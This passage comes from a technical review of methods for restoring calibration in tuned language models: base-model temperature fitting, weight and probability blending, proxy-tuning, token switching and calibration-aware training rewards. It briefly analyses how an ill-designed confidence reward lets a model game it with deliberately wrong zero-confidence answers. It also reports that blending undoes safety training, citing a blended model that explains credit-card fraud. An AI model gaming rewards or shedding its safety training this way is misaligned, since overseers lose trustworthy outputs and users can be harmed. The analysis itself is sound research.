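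The paper's explanation of why this works is less convincing than its results. In that explanation, a low ISE is a sign that the model settles on an answer early and keeps the same confidence through the remaining layers. But the ISE is highest when the scores are equal in every layer (1.10 for three layers) and low when one layer's score is far above the others. Multiplying all the scores by a constant above 1 also lowers the ISE, so matching it may be another way to estimate how much tuning has scaled up the scores. That would be useful on disagreement examples, where the final probabilities are a poor guide.

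Finding the exact layer may not matter much either. Starting three quarters of the way through the network on every question gave Llama-3.1-8B an ECE of 2.85%. The full method scored 2.87% in one of the paper's experiments and 2.38% in another, with margins of error up to 0.6 points. The two parts of the loss clearly matter, since the ISE term alone gave 6.1%, and using the KL divergence for agreements and the ISE for disagreements gave 5.5%.

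SupportCal's published comparisons don't include Dual-Align, so we can't say which handles disagreements better. SupportCal needs the option probabilities from several base models, while Dual-Align needs the hidden states of both models in a pair.

### Using another company's base model

DACA needs only the two models' probabilities for the same answer options, so the models don't have to share an architecture or even a developer. The DACA researchers could therefore use it to correct GPT-4o, even though OpenAI hasn't released that model's base version. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o had an ECE of 21.23%.

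| Base model used for the fit | Its own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.45% | 7.98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.99% | 7.82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.42% | 6.99% |

All three base models removed most of the error, and the best-calibrated one gave the best result, though the differences are small. The researchers report the same pattern for DeepSeek-V3, another very large model.

There is no obvious reason why a small model's confidence should suit a much stronger one. Suppose Gemma is 60% sure of an answer and is well calibrated. If GPT-4o chooses the same answer, the chance that it is right should be well above 60%, because a stronger model has picked it too. A temperature fitted to Gemma's 60% would therefore make GPT-4o underconfident on such questions. But the questions on which the two agree are probably easier than the others, so a temperature fitted on them could be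 too low for the rest and leave GPT-4o overconfident there. These errors seem to have roughly cancelled out here, but the method doesn't ensure that they will for another pair of models or another subject.

Correcting a tuned model with its own base model avoids part of this problem because the two are usually closer in accuracy. When DACA used their own base models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had remaining calibration errors of 3.5% and 3.9% on MedMCQA, about half of GPT-4o's. But these are different tuned models, so the choice of base model may not be the only reason for the gap. A cleaner test would be to correct one open model twice, once with its own base model and once with another company's.

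### What one temperature can't do

A single temperature gives the same confidence to any two questions with the same scores. Suppose a tuned model gives its choice 95% on every trivia and medical question, but is right on 90% of the trivia questions and 60% of the medical ones. With equal numbers of each, the best temperature lowers its confidence to about 75%, which is correct on average but 15 points too low for trivia and 15 too high for medicine. Fitting a temperature for each subject, as the DACA paper does on MMLU, solves this only if the system can identify which subject a question belongs to.

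The fitted temperature also doesn't depend on whether the base model agrees with a particular answer. In the 100-question example, the tuned model is equally confident whether or not the base model agrees, but it is right 83% of the time when they agree and 60% when they disagree. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* found that disagreement between models is higher on wrong answers precisely when a model keeps repeating the same answer. The base model's choice could therefore help catch confident mistakes, but only if the system still runs the base model. BaseCal takes more computation, but as Tan and colleagues designed it, it gives each answer its own estimate.

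Changing the temperature can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, but the new ranking doesn't reflect any new knowledge. If a model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% on one question and 70%, 30%, 0% and 0% on another, a temperature of 2 lowers the top confidence to 47% on the first and 60% on the second. If every question has only two options, the ranking never changes.

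On MedMCQA, DACA lowered Llama-3-70B's Brier score from 0.217 to 0.163, the same score as choosing the temperature with known answers. The ECE was only 3.5%, so miscalibration can explain little of the Brier score that remains at the best possible temperature. Most of it reflects how hard it is to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones using its probabilities.

A temperature never changes the order of the options within a question. Vector scaling can, because it adjusts each option letter separately, which might correct a tendency to choose A too often. When the researchers combined vector scaling with DACA, Qwen2.5-72B's ECE on MedMCQA was 4.1%, no better than the 3.9% from a single temperature. Vector scaling also applies the same adjustment to every question, so it can't target the questions that the base model gets right and the tuned model gets wrong. A higher temperature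 can lower the tuned model's confidence in those wrong answers, but replacing them requires a method that uses both models to choose the answer.

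## Can the two models be blended into one that answers?

BaseCal and DACA change the tuned model's confidence but keep its answers. A blend uses both models to produce the answer, so it might correct some of the tuned model's mistakes as well as its overconfidence. Developers can merge the two models' weights into one model, or run both and combine their predictions at each token.

### Averaging the weights

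Tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them, so each weight in the tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Interpolation puts every weight somewhere between the two values:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

A coefficient $\lambda$ of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the tuned model. The blend is an ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than either of them.

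In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used this kind of averaging to recover skills that RLHF had damaged. Their OpenLLaMA-3B model got worse at translation and reading comprehension as its reward rose. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and lost skills than nearly every alternative they tried, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. They didn't measure calibration, and they averaged an SFT model with an RLHF model, so the base model wasn't part of the blend.

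Hu and colleagues, who had found large rises in ECE after tuning, tested whether blending the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B could reverse them. They varied the proportions in steps of 0.1, and most of their results use spherical interpolation, which moves the weights along an arc instead of a straight line. They measured ECE on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks. They also measured accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as writing at least 400 words.

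These are some of the results for Gemma-3-12B:

| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 0.079 | 20.9% | 23.8% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

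The blends in the middle answer more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than either parent model, which changing the temperature could not achieve. But ECE rises almost linearly with $\lambda$, so the halfway blend removes only about half of the calibration error that tuning added. Adding accuracy to ECE gives an estimated average confidence of 93% for the tuned model, 84% at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 71% at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the model is right 44% of the time.

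Llama-3.1-8B gave the strongest calibration results. On BBH, the blend at $\lambda = 0.9$ scored 51.0% with an ECE of 0.074, while the tuned model scored 50.7% with an ECE of 0.198. On GPQA, the blend at $\lambda = 0.7$ scored 33.0% with an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320 for the tuned model. On these two tests, blending appears to improve calibration without reducing accuracy.

IFEval gives a different picture. Llama's score fell from 73.0% to 39.2% at $\lambda = 0.9$ and to 28.8% at $\lambda = 0.7$. Moving a tenth of the way back to the base model removed more than half of the instruction-following ability that tuning had added. The same step had very different effects on other models:

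| Model | IFEval, tuned | IFEval, $\lambda = 0.9$ | MMLU-Pro ECE, tuned | MMLU-Pro ECE, $\lambda = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.4% | 60.8% | 0.642 | 0.527 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.1% | 76.2% | 0.533 | 0.430 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.6% | 77.6% | 0.478 | 0.341 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.2% | 0.469 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 56.8% | 0.451 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 39.2% | 0.191 | 0.064 |

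The strongest evidence for blending comes from Gemma-3-27B. At $\lambda = 0.9$, its blend lost three points on IFEval and none on MATH, and gained two on MMLU-Pro. But its ECE was still 0.341, far too high for anyone to rely on its confidence. Llama's blend has a usable ECE but no longer follows instructions reliably. No published blend both keeps the tuned model's instruction following and gets close to the base model's calibration on MMLU-Pro.

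### Size, merging method and choice of coefficient

Hu and colleagues conclude that blending works better in larger models. On MMLU-Pro, the best blend beat the tuned model by less than one point for Gemma-3-4B and by more than four points for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions. Part of this gain only recovers accuracy lost in tuning, since the best blends beat the base model by about two points at 12 billion parameters and two and a half at 27 billion. In the Qwen models, the gain over the tuned model doesn't rise steadily with size. It was about five points at 3 billion parameters but less than three at 7 billion.

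The best coefficient for MMLU-Pro and GPQA was around 0.4 to 0.5 in the larger Gemma models, and the researchers suggest 0.5 as a simple default. That works well for multiple-choice questions but poorly for an assistant, because at 0.5 IFEval scores fell by about 30 points for both of the larger Gemma models, by 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 49 for Llama.

They also tried straight-line interpolation and DARE-TIES, which randomly discards some of the changes tuning made to the weights and enlarges the rest to compensate. All three methods gave similar accuracy and ECE on the multiple-choice tests. Instruction following was less predictable. For Qwen2.5-7B at $\lambda = 0.7$, spherical and straight-line interpolation both had an ECE of 0.192 on MMLU-Pro, but spherical interpolation scored 55.8% on IFEval and straight-line interpolation scored 34.0%.

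Going past the tuned model worsens both benchmark scores and calibration. Doubling the changes that tuning had made to Gemma-3-12B ($\lambda = 2$) reduced IFEval to 10.3%, MATH to 0.6% and MMLU-Pro to 11.6%, and raised ECE to 0.672.

Hu and colleagues suggest that blending helps because tuning pushes the weights into a narrow region where the model is very confident, and blending moves them back towards a broader one. They say they have no formal theory of why a blend can be more accurate than either original model. Blending different layers in different proportions might give a better trade-off. Lin and colleagues found that the best proportions varied between layers, and that averaging the lower layers improved both reward and the older skills.

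It isn't clear how blending compares with temperature scaling on calibration alone. Hu and colleagues argue that temperature scaling needs known answers for each task and can't improve accuracy, but they don't report its ECE on their models. They don't report AUROC either, so a blend could have a lower ECE only because it is less confident about everything. A developer could also keep $\lambda$ high enough to preserve instruction following, then fit a temperature to the blended model to correct its confidence.

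### Diversity and safety

Blending also made the answers more varied. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many distinct ideas a model produces for one open-ended prompt, some blends of Gemma-3-12B gave more varied answers than the tuned model, and the answers were still useful. On SimBench, where models predict how groups of people will divide between possible answers, the best blend scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model. SimBench rewards well-spread probabilities, but it doesn't measure calibration.

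Tuning also teaches a model to avoid harmful output, but blending can undo much of this training. Hu and colleagues tested blends on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text on which a higher score means safer output. Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 after tuning and 43.2 before it. At $\lambda = 0.9$ its score had already dropped to 58.2, though it followed instructions on IFEval almost as well as the tuned model. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3. A blend can therefore look like a slightly better calibrated version of the tuned model but be much less safe.

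The researchers reply that the base models are already public and that no blend is less safe than its base. Their figures for Qwen don't quite support the second claim, because most of its blends scored a little worse than the base model on both ToxiGen and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The differences are only one to three points, so they may be noise. The first claim is a reasonable argument about publishing blended weights, but it doesn't help a company that wants to offer a blend to customers, because the company would otherwise use the tuned model.

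### Averaging the probabilities

A system that runs both models can leave their weights alone and average their probabilities:

$$p(y) = w\,p_{\text{base}}(y) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{tuned}}(y)$$

Forecasters call an average of probability forecasts a linear pool. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces its use for combining experts' probabilities back to at least 1961. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that an average of calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated if the forecasts differ.

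The yes-or-no case takes only a few lines to prove. Let $Y$ be 1 if "yes" is right and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two calibrated forecasts. Whenever the first forecast is $p_1$, "yes" is right in a share $p_1$ of cases, so $\mathbb{E}[Yp_1] = \mathbb{E}[p_1^2]$. The same is true of $p_2$. If the average $\bar p = wp_1 + (1-w)p_2$ were calibrated, $\mathbb{E}[Y\bar p]$ would have to equal $\mathbb{E}[\bar p^2]$. But multiplying out the square gives

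$$\mathbb{E}[Y\bar p] - \mathbb{E}[\bar p^{\,2}] = w(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(p_1-p_2)^2\right]$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the two forecasts are always equal or one of them has no weight. A positive value means the average is too cautious. "Yes" tends to be right more often than the average implies when the average is high, and less often than it implies when the average is low.

The average is too cautious when the models have independent evidence, because it leaves out what the second source adds. Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and two calibrated models each give "yes" 70% from independent evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Together they raise the odds to 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84%, but the average is still 70%. If both models had relied on the same evidence, the second forecast would add nothing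 and 70% would be correct.

A tuned model usually isn't calibrated, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, and the average can be overconfident instead. If the base model gives 70% and the tuned model, with the same knowledge, inflates that to 99%, their average is 84.5%, which is better than 99% but still 14.5 points too high. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that pooling tends to spread forecasts out, which helps explain why it works well for overconfident sources.

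A real pair of models is closer to the second case, because the two share their pretraining and tuning usually adds little factual knowledge. Across the eight pairs that Hu and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, the largest change in accuracy was a gain of five points, for Llama-3.1-8B. If tuning added no knowledge, any weight on the tuned model's inflated probability would make the confidence worse, and we would do better to use the base model's probability alone, as BaseCal does.

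But real pairs often choose different answers, and then the tuned model's choice may be informative. How well an equal-weight average works depends on how much the tuned model has learned. In the earlier example with 100 yes-or-no questions, the base model gives its answers 70%, the tuned model gives its own 99%, and they disagree on 30 questions. The average for the tuned model's choice is 84.5% when they agree and 64.5% when they don't. The tuned model was right on 83% and 60% of these questions, so the average is almost calibrated and, unlike a single temperature, it lowers the confidence on disagreements. If the tuned model had been right on only half of the disagreements and the base model's total were unchanged, the average would be about 6 points too high on agreements and 14.5 points too high on disagreements.

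Averaging also does little to correct the tuned model's mistakes. In this example, the average picks the tuned model's choice whenever the two models disagree, because 99% outweighs 70%. It would pick the base model's choice only if $w$ were above 0.71. A plain average gives more influence to the more confident model, which is usually the one with inflated probabilities.

According to Gneiting and Ranjan, one would ideally combine the information behind the forecasts instead of the forecasts themselves. Since that is rarely possible, the best practical target is the true probability of an outcome given both forecasts. Ranjan and Gneiting get closer to this target by passing the average of the forecasts through an adjustable curve, the beta cumulative distribution function. The curve can make the average more or less extreme, but fitting it requires past cases with known outcomes. The same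 data could be used to calibrate the tuned model directly, so the base model is worth including only if it adds information.

### Averaging the scores

The alternative is to combine the models' scores before the softmax. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call their version DeRa. At each token, it uses

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left[\lambda\, z_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

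where $z_{\text{ref}}$ contains the scores of the reference model from before preference tuning. They used an SFT model for this, but note that a pretrained model would also work.

Developers can use this formula to imitate a stronger or weaker KL penalty without retraining. At the KL-penalty optimum, the ratio of tuned to reference probability is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Raising that ratio to the power $\lambda$ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is what training with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced. The match is exact for whole responses from a perfectly trained model, but approximate when the system applies the formula one token at a time.

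In the earlier calculation for a reward based on correctness, tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ raised a calibrated 70% to 99.2%. Mixing the two models' scores with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers this to 94.5%, and $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers it to 77.7%, the same as training with $\beta = 1$. The confidence returns to 70% only at $\lambda = 0$, which removes the tuning entirely. Averaging scores also leaves more overconfidence than averaging probabilities. With equal weights on 70% and 99%, averaging scores gives 93.8%, while averaging probabilities gives 84.5%.

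A related method is to interpolate the two models' weights. If tuning has changed the weights only slightly, a small step in the weights changes the scores roughly in proportion, so the blended model's scores are close to the mixture above. Tianlin Liu and colleagues found that combining weights was feasible but performed worse than combining scores. However, combining weights takes much less time and memory when generating text, because DeRa doubles both. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this doubling by training one model to reproduce the mixed distribution.

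Mixing scores also weakens safety training. Tianlin Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B models how to make a fake credit card. At $\lambda = 0$ the response gave instructions. At 1/6 it first refused to condone crime but then gave a general overview. At 1 it strongly advised against the idea, and at 10 the text started to lose coherence. The paper's experiments cover summaries, dialogue and reducing hallucination. Hallucination concerns the content of a model's answers, not whether its probabilities match its accuracy.

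### Adding another model's tuning

A developer may have a large base model but only a small tuned one. Proxy-tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced, adds the effect of tuning a small model to the large model's scores:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left[z_{\text{large base}} + \left(z_{\text{small tuned}} - z_{\text{small base}}\right)\right]$$

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had derived an equivalent formula from the KL-penalty optimum. They think of the large base model as the source of knowledge and the difference between the small tuned and base models as the source of behaviour. In their experiments, using a larger base model mostly improved factual accuracy, while computing the difference from larger models mostly improved helpfulness.

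Blending the models works well for producing useful answers. Alisa Liu and colleagues used a pair of 7-billion-parameter models to steer the Llama-2-70B base model. This raised its win rate on open-ended instructions from 3.7% to 88.0%, close to the 90.4% of the official 70-billion-parameter chat model. The steered model scored only 32.0% on grade-school mathematics, well below the chat model's 51.8%. But 92.3% of its answers on TruthfulQA were truthful, compared with 85.8% for the chat model. This suggests that tuning the large model directly had damaged some of its knowledge. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports similar success with Llama 3.1, where the combination beat both the large base model and the small tuned one.

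Nothing in proxy-tuning's design removes overconfidence. If all three models are the same size, the base scores cancel and the formula returns the tuned model. With a smaller pair, the large model takes on whatever overconfidence the small one gained from tuning. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the large base model gives it 70% while the small base model gives it 60%. Under the KL formula with $\beta = 0.1$, tuning adds 2 to the small model's log-odds, which raises the large model's confidence in "yes" to 94.5%. If the small base model gives "yes" only 40%, tuning subtracts 2, and the large model's confidence drops to 24%, making the wrong answer more likely.

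The damage could be smaller in practice. Alisa Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning mainly promotes reasoning and style words. If it barely changes the scores of factual words, the combined model should mostly keep the large base model's probabilities for them. Truthfulness scores don't measure this, because a model can give more true answers and still be overconfident about all of them. Measuring the combined model's ECE on option letters would be a simple test.

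Multiplying the difference by a number below 1 weakens the tuning. When the large and small base models are the same model, this is the same as DeRa with the model from before any tuning as its reference.

### Switching between the models

A system can also use one model for some tokens and the other for the rest. BACo, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, developed, makes this choice with a simple rule. If the base model's most likely next token has a probability below a threshold $\gamma$, the system samples from the base model:

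$$p(y) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{base}}(y) & \text{if } \max_{y'} p_{\text{base}}(y') < \gamma \\ p_{\text{tuned}}(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best version always uses the tuned model when that model's top choice is punctuation or formatting, and it switches models only between words. When $\gamma$ is higher, the base model generates more of the tokens and the output is more varied.

BACo is designed to make responses both varied and good. In a preliminary test with ten responses per prompt, the Llama-3-8B base model gave about eight that differed in meaning and the tuned model fewer than three, but a reward model scored the tuned responses far higher (7.62 against 1.28). Across three kinds of open-ended task, BACo balanced diversity and quality better than the other methods, with an average area under its diversity-quality curve of 0.403, compared with 0.261 for the next best.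 Human judges preferred its variety to the tuned model's on 79% of the NoveltyBench prompts and rated its responses higher for quality (4.04 out of 5, against 2.83). On GSM8K, BACo gave more varied solutions than the tuned model at similar accuracy.

Wang and colleagues measured diversity and quality but not calibration, and a system can do well on the first two without being calibrated. Varied suggestions are good when someone asks where to go on holiday, but a question about a country's capital has only one right answer. With a calibrated base model, the share of sampled responses that give a particular answer matches the chance that the answer is right. However, as Christiano's example showed, responding with a single sample is less accurate than always giving the top answer.

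The rule could also create an abrupt jump in confidence. With $\gamma = 0.8$, if the base model gives an answer 79%, the system keeps that probability. If the base model gives it 81%, the system switches to the tuned model, which might give it 99%. Confidence would be reasonable below the threshold but inflated above it, where users are most likely to trust the reported probability.

*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the calibration of these output blends. The researchers had three versions of one model take turns writing 50 tokens at a time: the Llama-3.1-8B base, and the Tülu 3 models after SFT and after further alignment. A small language model, the switcher, chose which version should continue. They trained the switcher by trying each version at many points in a response and seeing which led to the best final result. One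 of their 18 tests, AbstainQA, measures how reliably a model declines to answer when it should.

| Method | AbstainQA score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 62.9 |
| After SFT | 49.4 |
| After further alignment | 44.4 |
| Merged scores | 12.9 |
| Proxy-tuning | 26.4 |
| Averaged weights ("greedy soup") | 60.7 |
| Switching, one switcher for all tasks | 60.7 |
| Switching, switcher trained for this task | 74.2 |

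The base model beat both tuned versions, which fits the pattern in their calibration. Averaging the weights kept most of its advantage, but merging the scores did far worse than any of the three models alone. Merging the scores also lost most of the benefits of tuning. On CocoNot, a safety test, the merged system scored 16.7, compared with 11.9 for the base model and 53.1 for the final model.

Only the switcher trained specifically for AbstainQA, using scored answers from that task, clearly beat the base model. All the scores are multiples of 1/178, which suggests the test had only 178 questions, so a gap of two or three points means little. Calibration also requires more than the one good threshold needed to abstain at the right time, because the confidence must be right at every level.

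## Can tuning keep calibration, so that no second model is needed?

The methods so far all start with a tuned model that is already overconfident. A developer who controls the training could instead try to produce one model that is both helpful and calibrated, either by keeping it close to an earlier, better calibrated version of itself as it learns or by changing what the training rewards.

### Holding on to an earlier model

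In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) tried the first idea on RoBERTa, a small model pretrained to fill in masked words. Before fine-tuning, it was fairly well calibrated at this task, with an ECE between 2.7% and 7.5% on seven collections of text. After three epochs of fine-tuning to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, it was almost 100% confident in its judgements even on Wikipedia text, where the task made no sense.

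Their remedy was to keep training the model on its old task, filling in masked words in ordinary text, while it learned the new one. A KL term penalized it for departing from the original model's probabilities for those words, so the original model is needed only during training. With this method, ECE fell from 2.4% to 0.9% on question pairs, and from 10.1% to 1.3% on pairs of tweets, which the model hadn't trained on. Accuracy improved or stayed within a percentage point of that from ordinary fine-tuning.

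Updating only a few weights was less dependable. LoRA lowered ECE on question pairs but raised it from 1.4% to 5.1% on a test of choosing how a scene continues. All of these models were classifiers with a handful of labels, so the results are only limited evidence about chat assistants.

EUA-Cal, which Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, introduced in October 2026, uses a later anchor. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. EUA-Cal freezes the checkpoint from around that minimum, which the researchers find with held-out questions, and trains with the loss

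$$-\log p_y + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $y$ is the correct option and $p^{\text{early}}$ contains the frozen checkpoint's probabilities. The probabilities $q$ also come from that checkpoint, but from its hidden features. For each option, the method averages the features of the training questions where that option is correct. The closer a question's features are to an option's average, the higher $q$ is for that option.

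We can work out what the first penalty does to a single training question. With $\beta = 0$, the loss is lowest at

$$p_k = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{k=y\} + \alpha\, p_k^{\text{early}}}{1+\alpha}$$

Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of the right answer towards 100% on every question. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the target is instead 99.8% if the early checkpoint gave the right answer a probability of 99%, 95% if it gave 70%, and 88% if it gave 30%. The tuned model therefore stays less confident on questions where the early checkpoint was uncertain.

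These are the results for Llama3-8B. In the last three rows, the model trained only on ARC-Easy.

| Training questions | Test questions | ECE, ordinary | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 17.2% | 3.6% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 6.5% | 1.7% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| SciQ | SciQ | 6.4% | 2.2% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
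| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 18.3% | 9.3% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| ARC-Easy | SciQ | 6.7% | 2.5% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

EUA-Cal cuts the error by about half or more in every row, but the error is still large on the harder unfamiliar questions. The anchor also has to be well calibrated. With a late checkpoint as the anchor, ECE on ARC-Easy was 6.6%, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. That comparison doesn't show how well the base model would work as the anchor.

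### Fine-tuning a finished model on marked questions

Outsiders often have only the finished model, without the versions that came before preference training. Xiao and colleagues, who had linked preference collapse to overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, designed a remedy for that case. They took their four overconfident models and fine-tuned them on 3,000 questions with known answers from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, using the usual SFT loss on the answer letter. These are the ECEs on new questions from the same three sets and on ARC-Challenge:

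| Model | Same sets: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

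Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the same sets by one to four percentage points. The fine-tuned models' open-ended answers didn't seem to get worse. When GPT-4 compared them with the original models' answers, they won 46% to 62% of the time.

SFT repairs calibration here but harmed it in LLaMA-7B. One likely reason is that the models here got only 43% to 63% of the questions right beforehand, so the log loss often penalized their confidence. The repair looks less complete when we measure calibration across every option, not only the chosen one. On that measure, temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning for all four models on the same sets (0.034 against 0.058 for Tülu 3, for example).

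Xiao and colleagues also describe a limit, which is the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. Below it, in the "calibratable regime", a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable regime", some calibration error has to remain. They place a second version of their method in the non-calibratable regime. This version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, and adds a penalty for calibration error. Accuracy on the same sets rose to between 83% and 85% for three of the models, but their ECE was 0.09 to 0.10, higher than with the first version.

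The threshold holds by definition, but the definition doesn't put it below the accuracy a model can reach. A model that is right 83% of the time could give every option it chooses 83%, which would bring its ECE to zero without changing any answers. Fitting a temperature afterwards would also keep every answer. The trade-off seems to reflect the solutions this training finds rather than a limit on what one model can do. The penalty can't work alone, however, because a model trained only to reduce calibration error drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

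### Rewarding an honest number

RLCR, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe it, extends the right-or-wrong reward of RLVR. It asks the model to state a confidence $c$ as well and subtracts the squared error of that number:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

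$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

For an answer with $p = 0.7$:

| Stated confidence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Stating 0.7 is best. The $p^2$ term also means that the model still earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term is essential. If the reward were only $-(c-z)^2$, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an answer with an honest 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. Weighting the squared error too heavily causes the same problem. With double weight, an honest attempt at a question with $p = 0.3$ scores −0.12 on average, while a deliberate mistake scores 0.

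RLCR needs a way to check each answer automatically, which chat training usually lacks. Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO that don't need an answer key. The first, PPO-M, uses the corrected reward model described earlier. They train this model to prefer a high confidence score on the better response in a pair and a low one on the worse response.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the response, and adjusts that score $\hat r$ according to the stated confidence $s$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and a running average of past scores $\bar r$:

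$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If a response scores one point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, these adjustments are reversed.

This moves stated confidence in the right direction but doesn't make the number accurate. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so expected reward is highest at full confidence when the answer is expected to score above average, and at zero confidence when it is expected to score below, never at an intermediate value such as 70%. The scores are also the reward model's estimates of quality, which isn't the same as correctness.

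Even so, PPO-C often improved calibration. Compared with ordinary PPO, it lowered Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 on CommonsenseQA with direct answers, and from 0.257 to 0.155 on GSM8K with written reasoning, where accuracy also rose from 73.9% to 76.4%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, hardly changed (8.00 for ordinary PPO, 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C). Discrimination remained weak, with an AUROC rarely above 0.65. When the model answered GSM8K without written reasoning, it was right about one time in ten, and ECE was still 0.80 with PPO-C. Much of the gain seems to come from lower confidence overall rather than from better identifying wrong answers.

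### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how RLVR changes a model's confidence during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics using GRPO with a plain right-or-wrong reward, and computed its confidence from token probabilities. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less between answers.

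However, the overall ECE on five sets of problems fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. A second measure isolates overconfidence by counting only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so where the model was overconfident, it was more so after training.

They argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration creates a conflict. Confidence tends to be higher on right answers, so a training step that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, even when the model is overconfident and its confidence should fall. RLCR's formula shows that the two goals are compatible at the optimum, so the conflict can only arise during training, before the model reaches that optimum.

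Their method, DCPO, splits each response in two. The tokens of the reasoning and answer learn only from correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence learn only from

$$R_c = -\left|\,c - t\,\right|, \qquad t = \lambda\,\bar a + (1-\lambda)\,z$$

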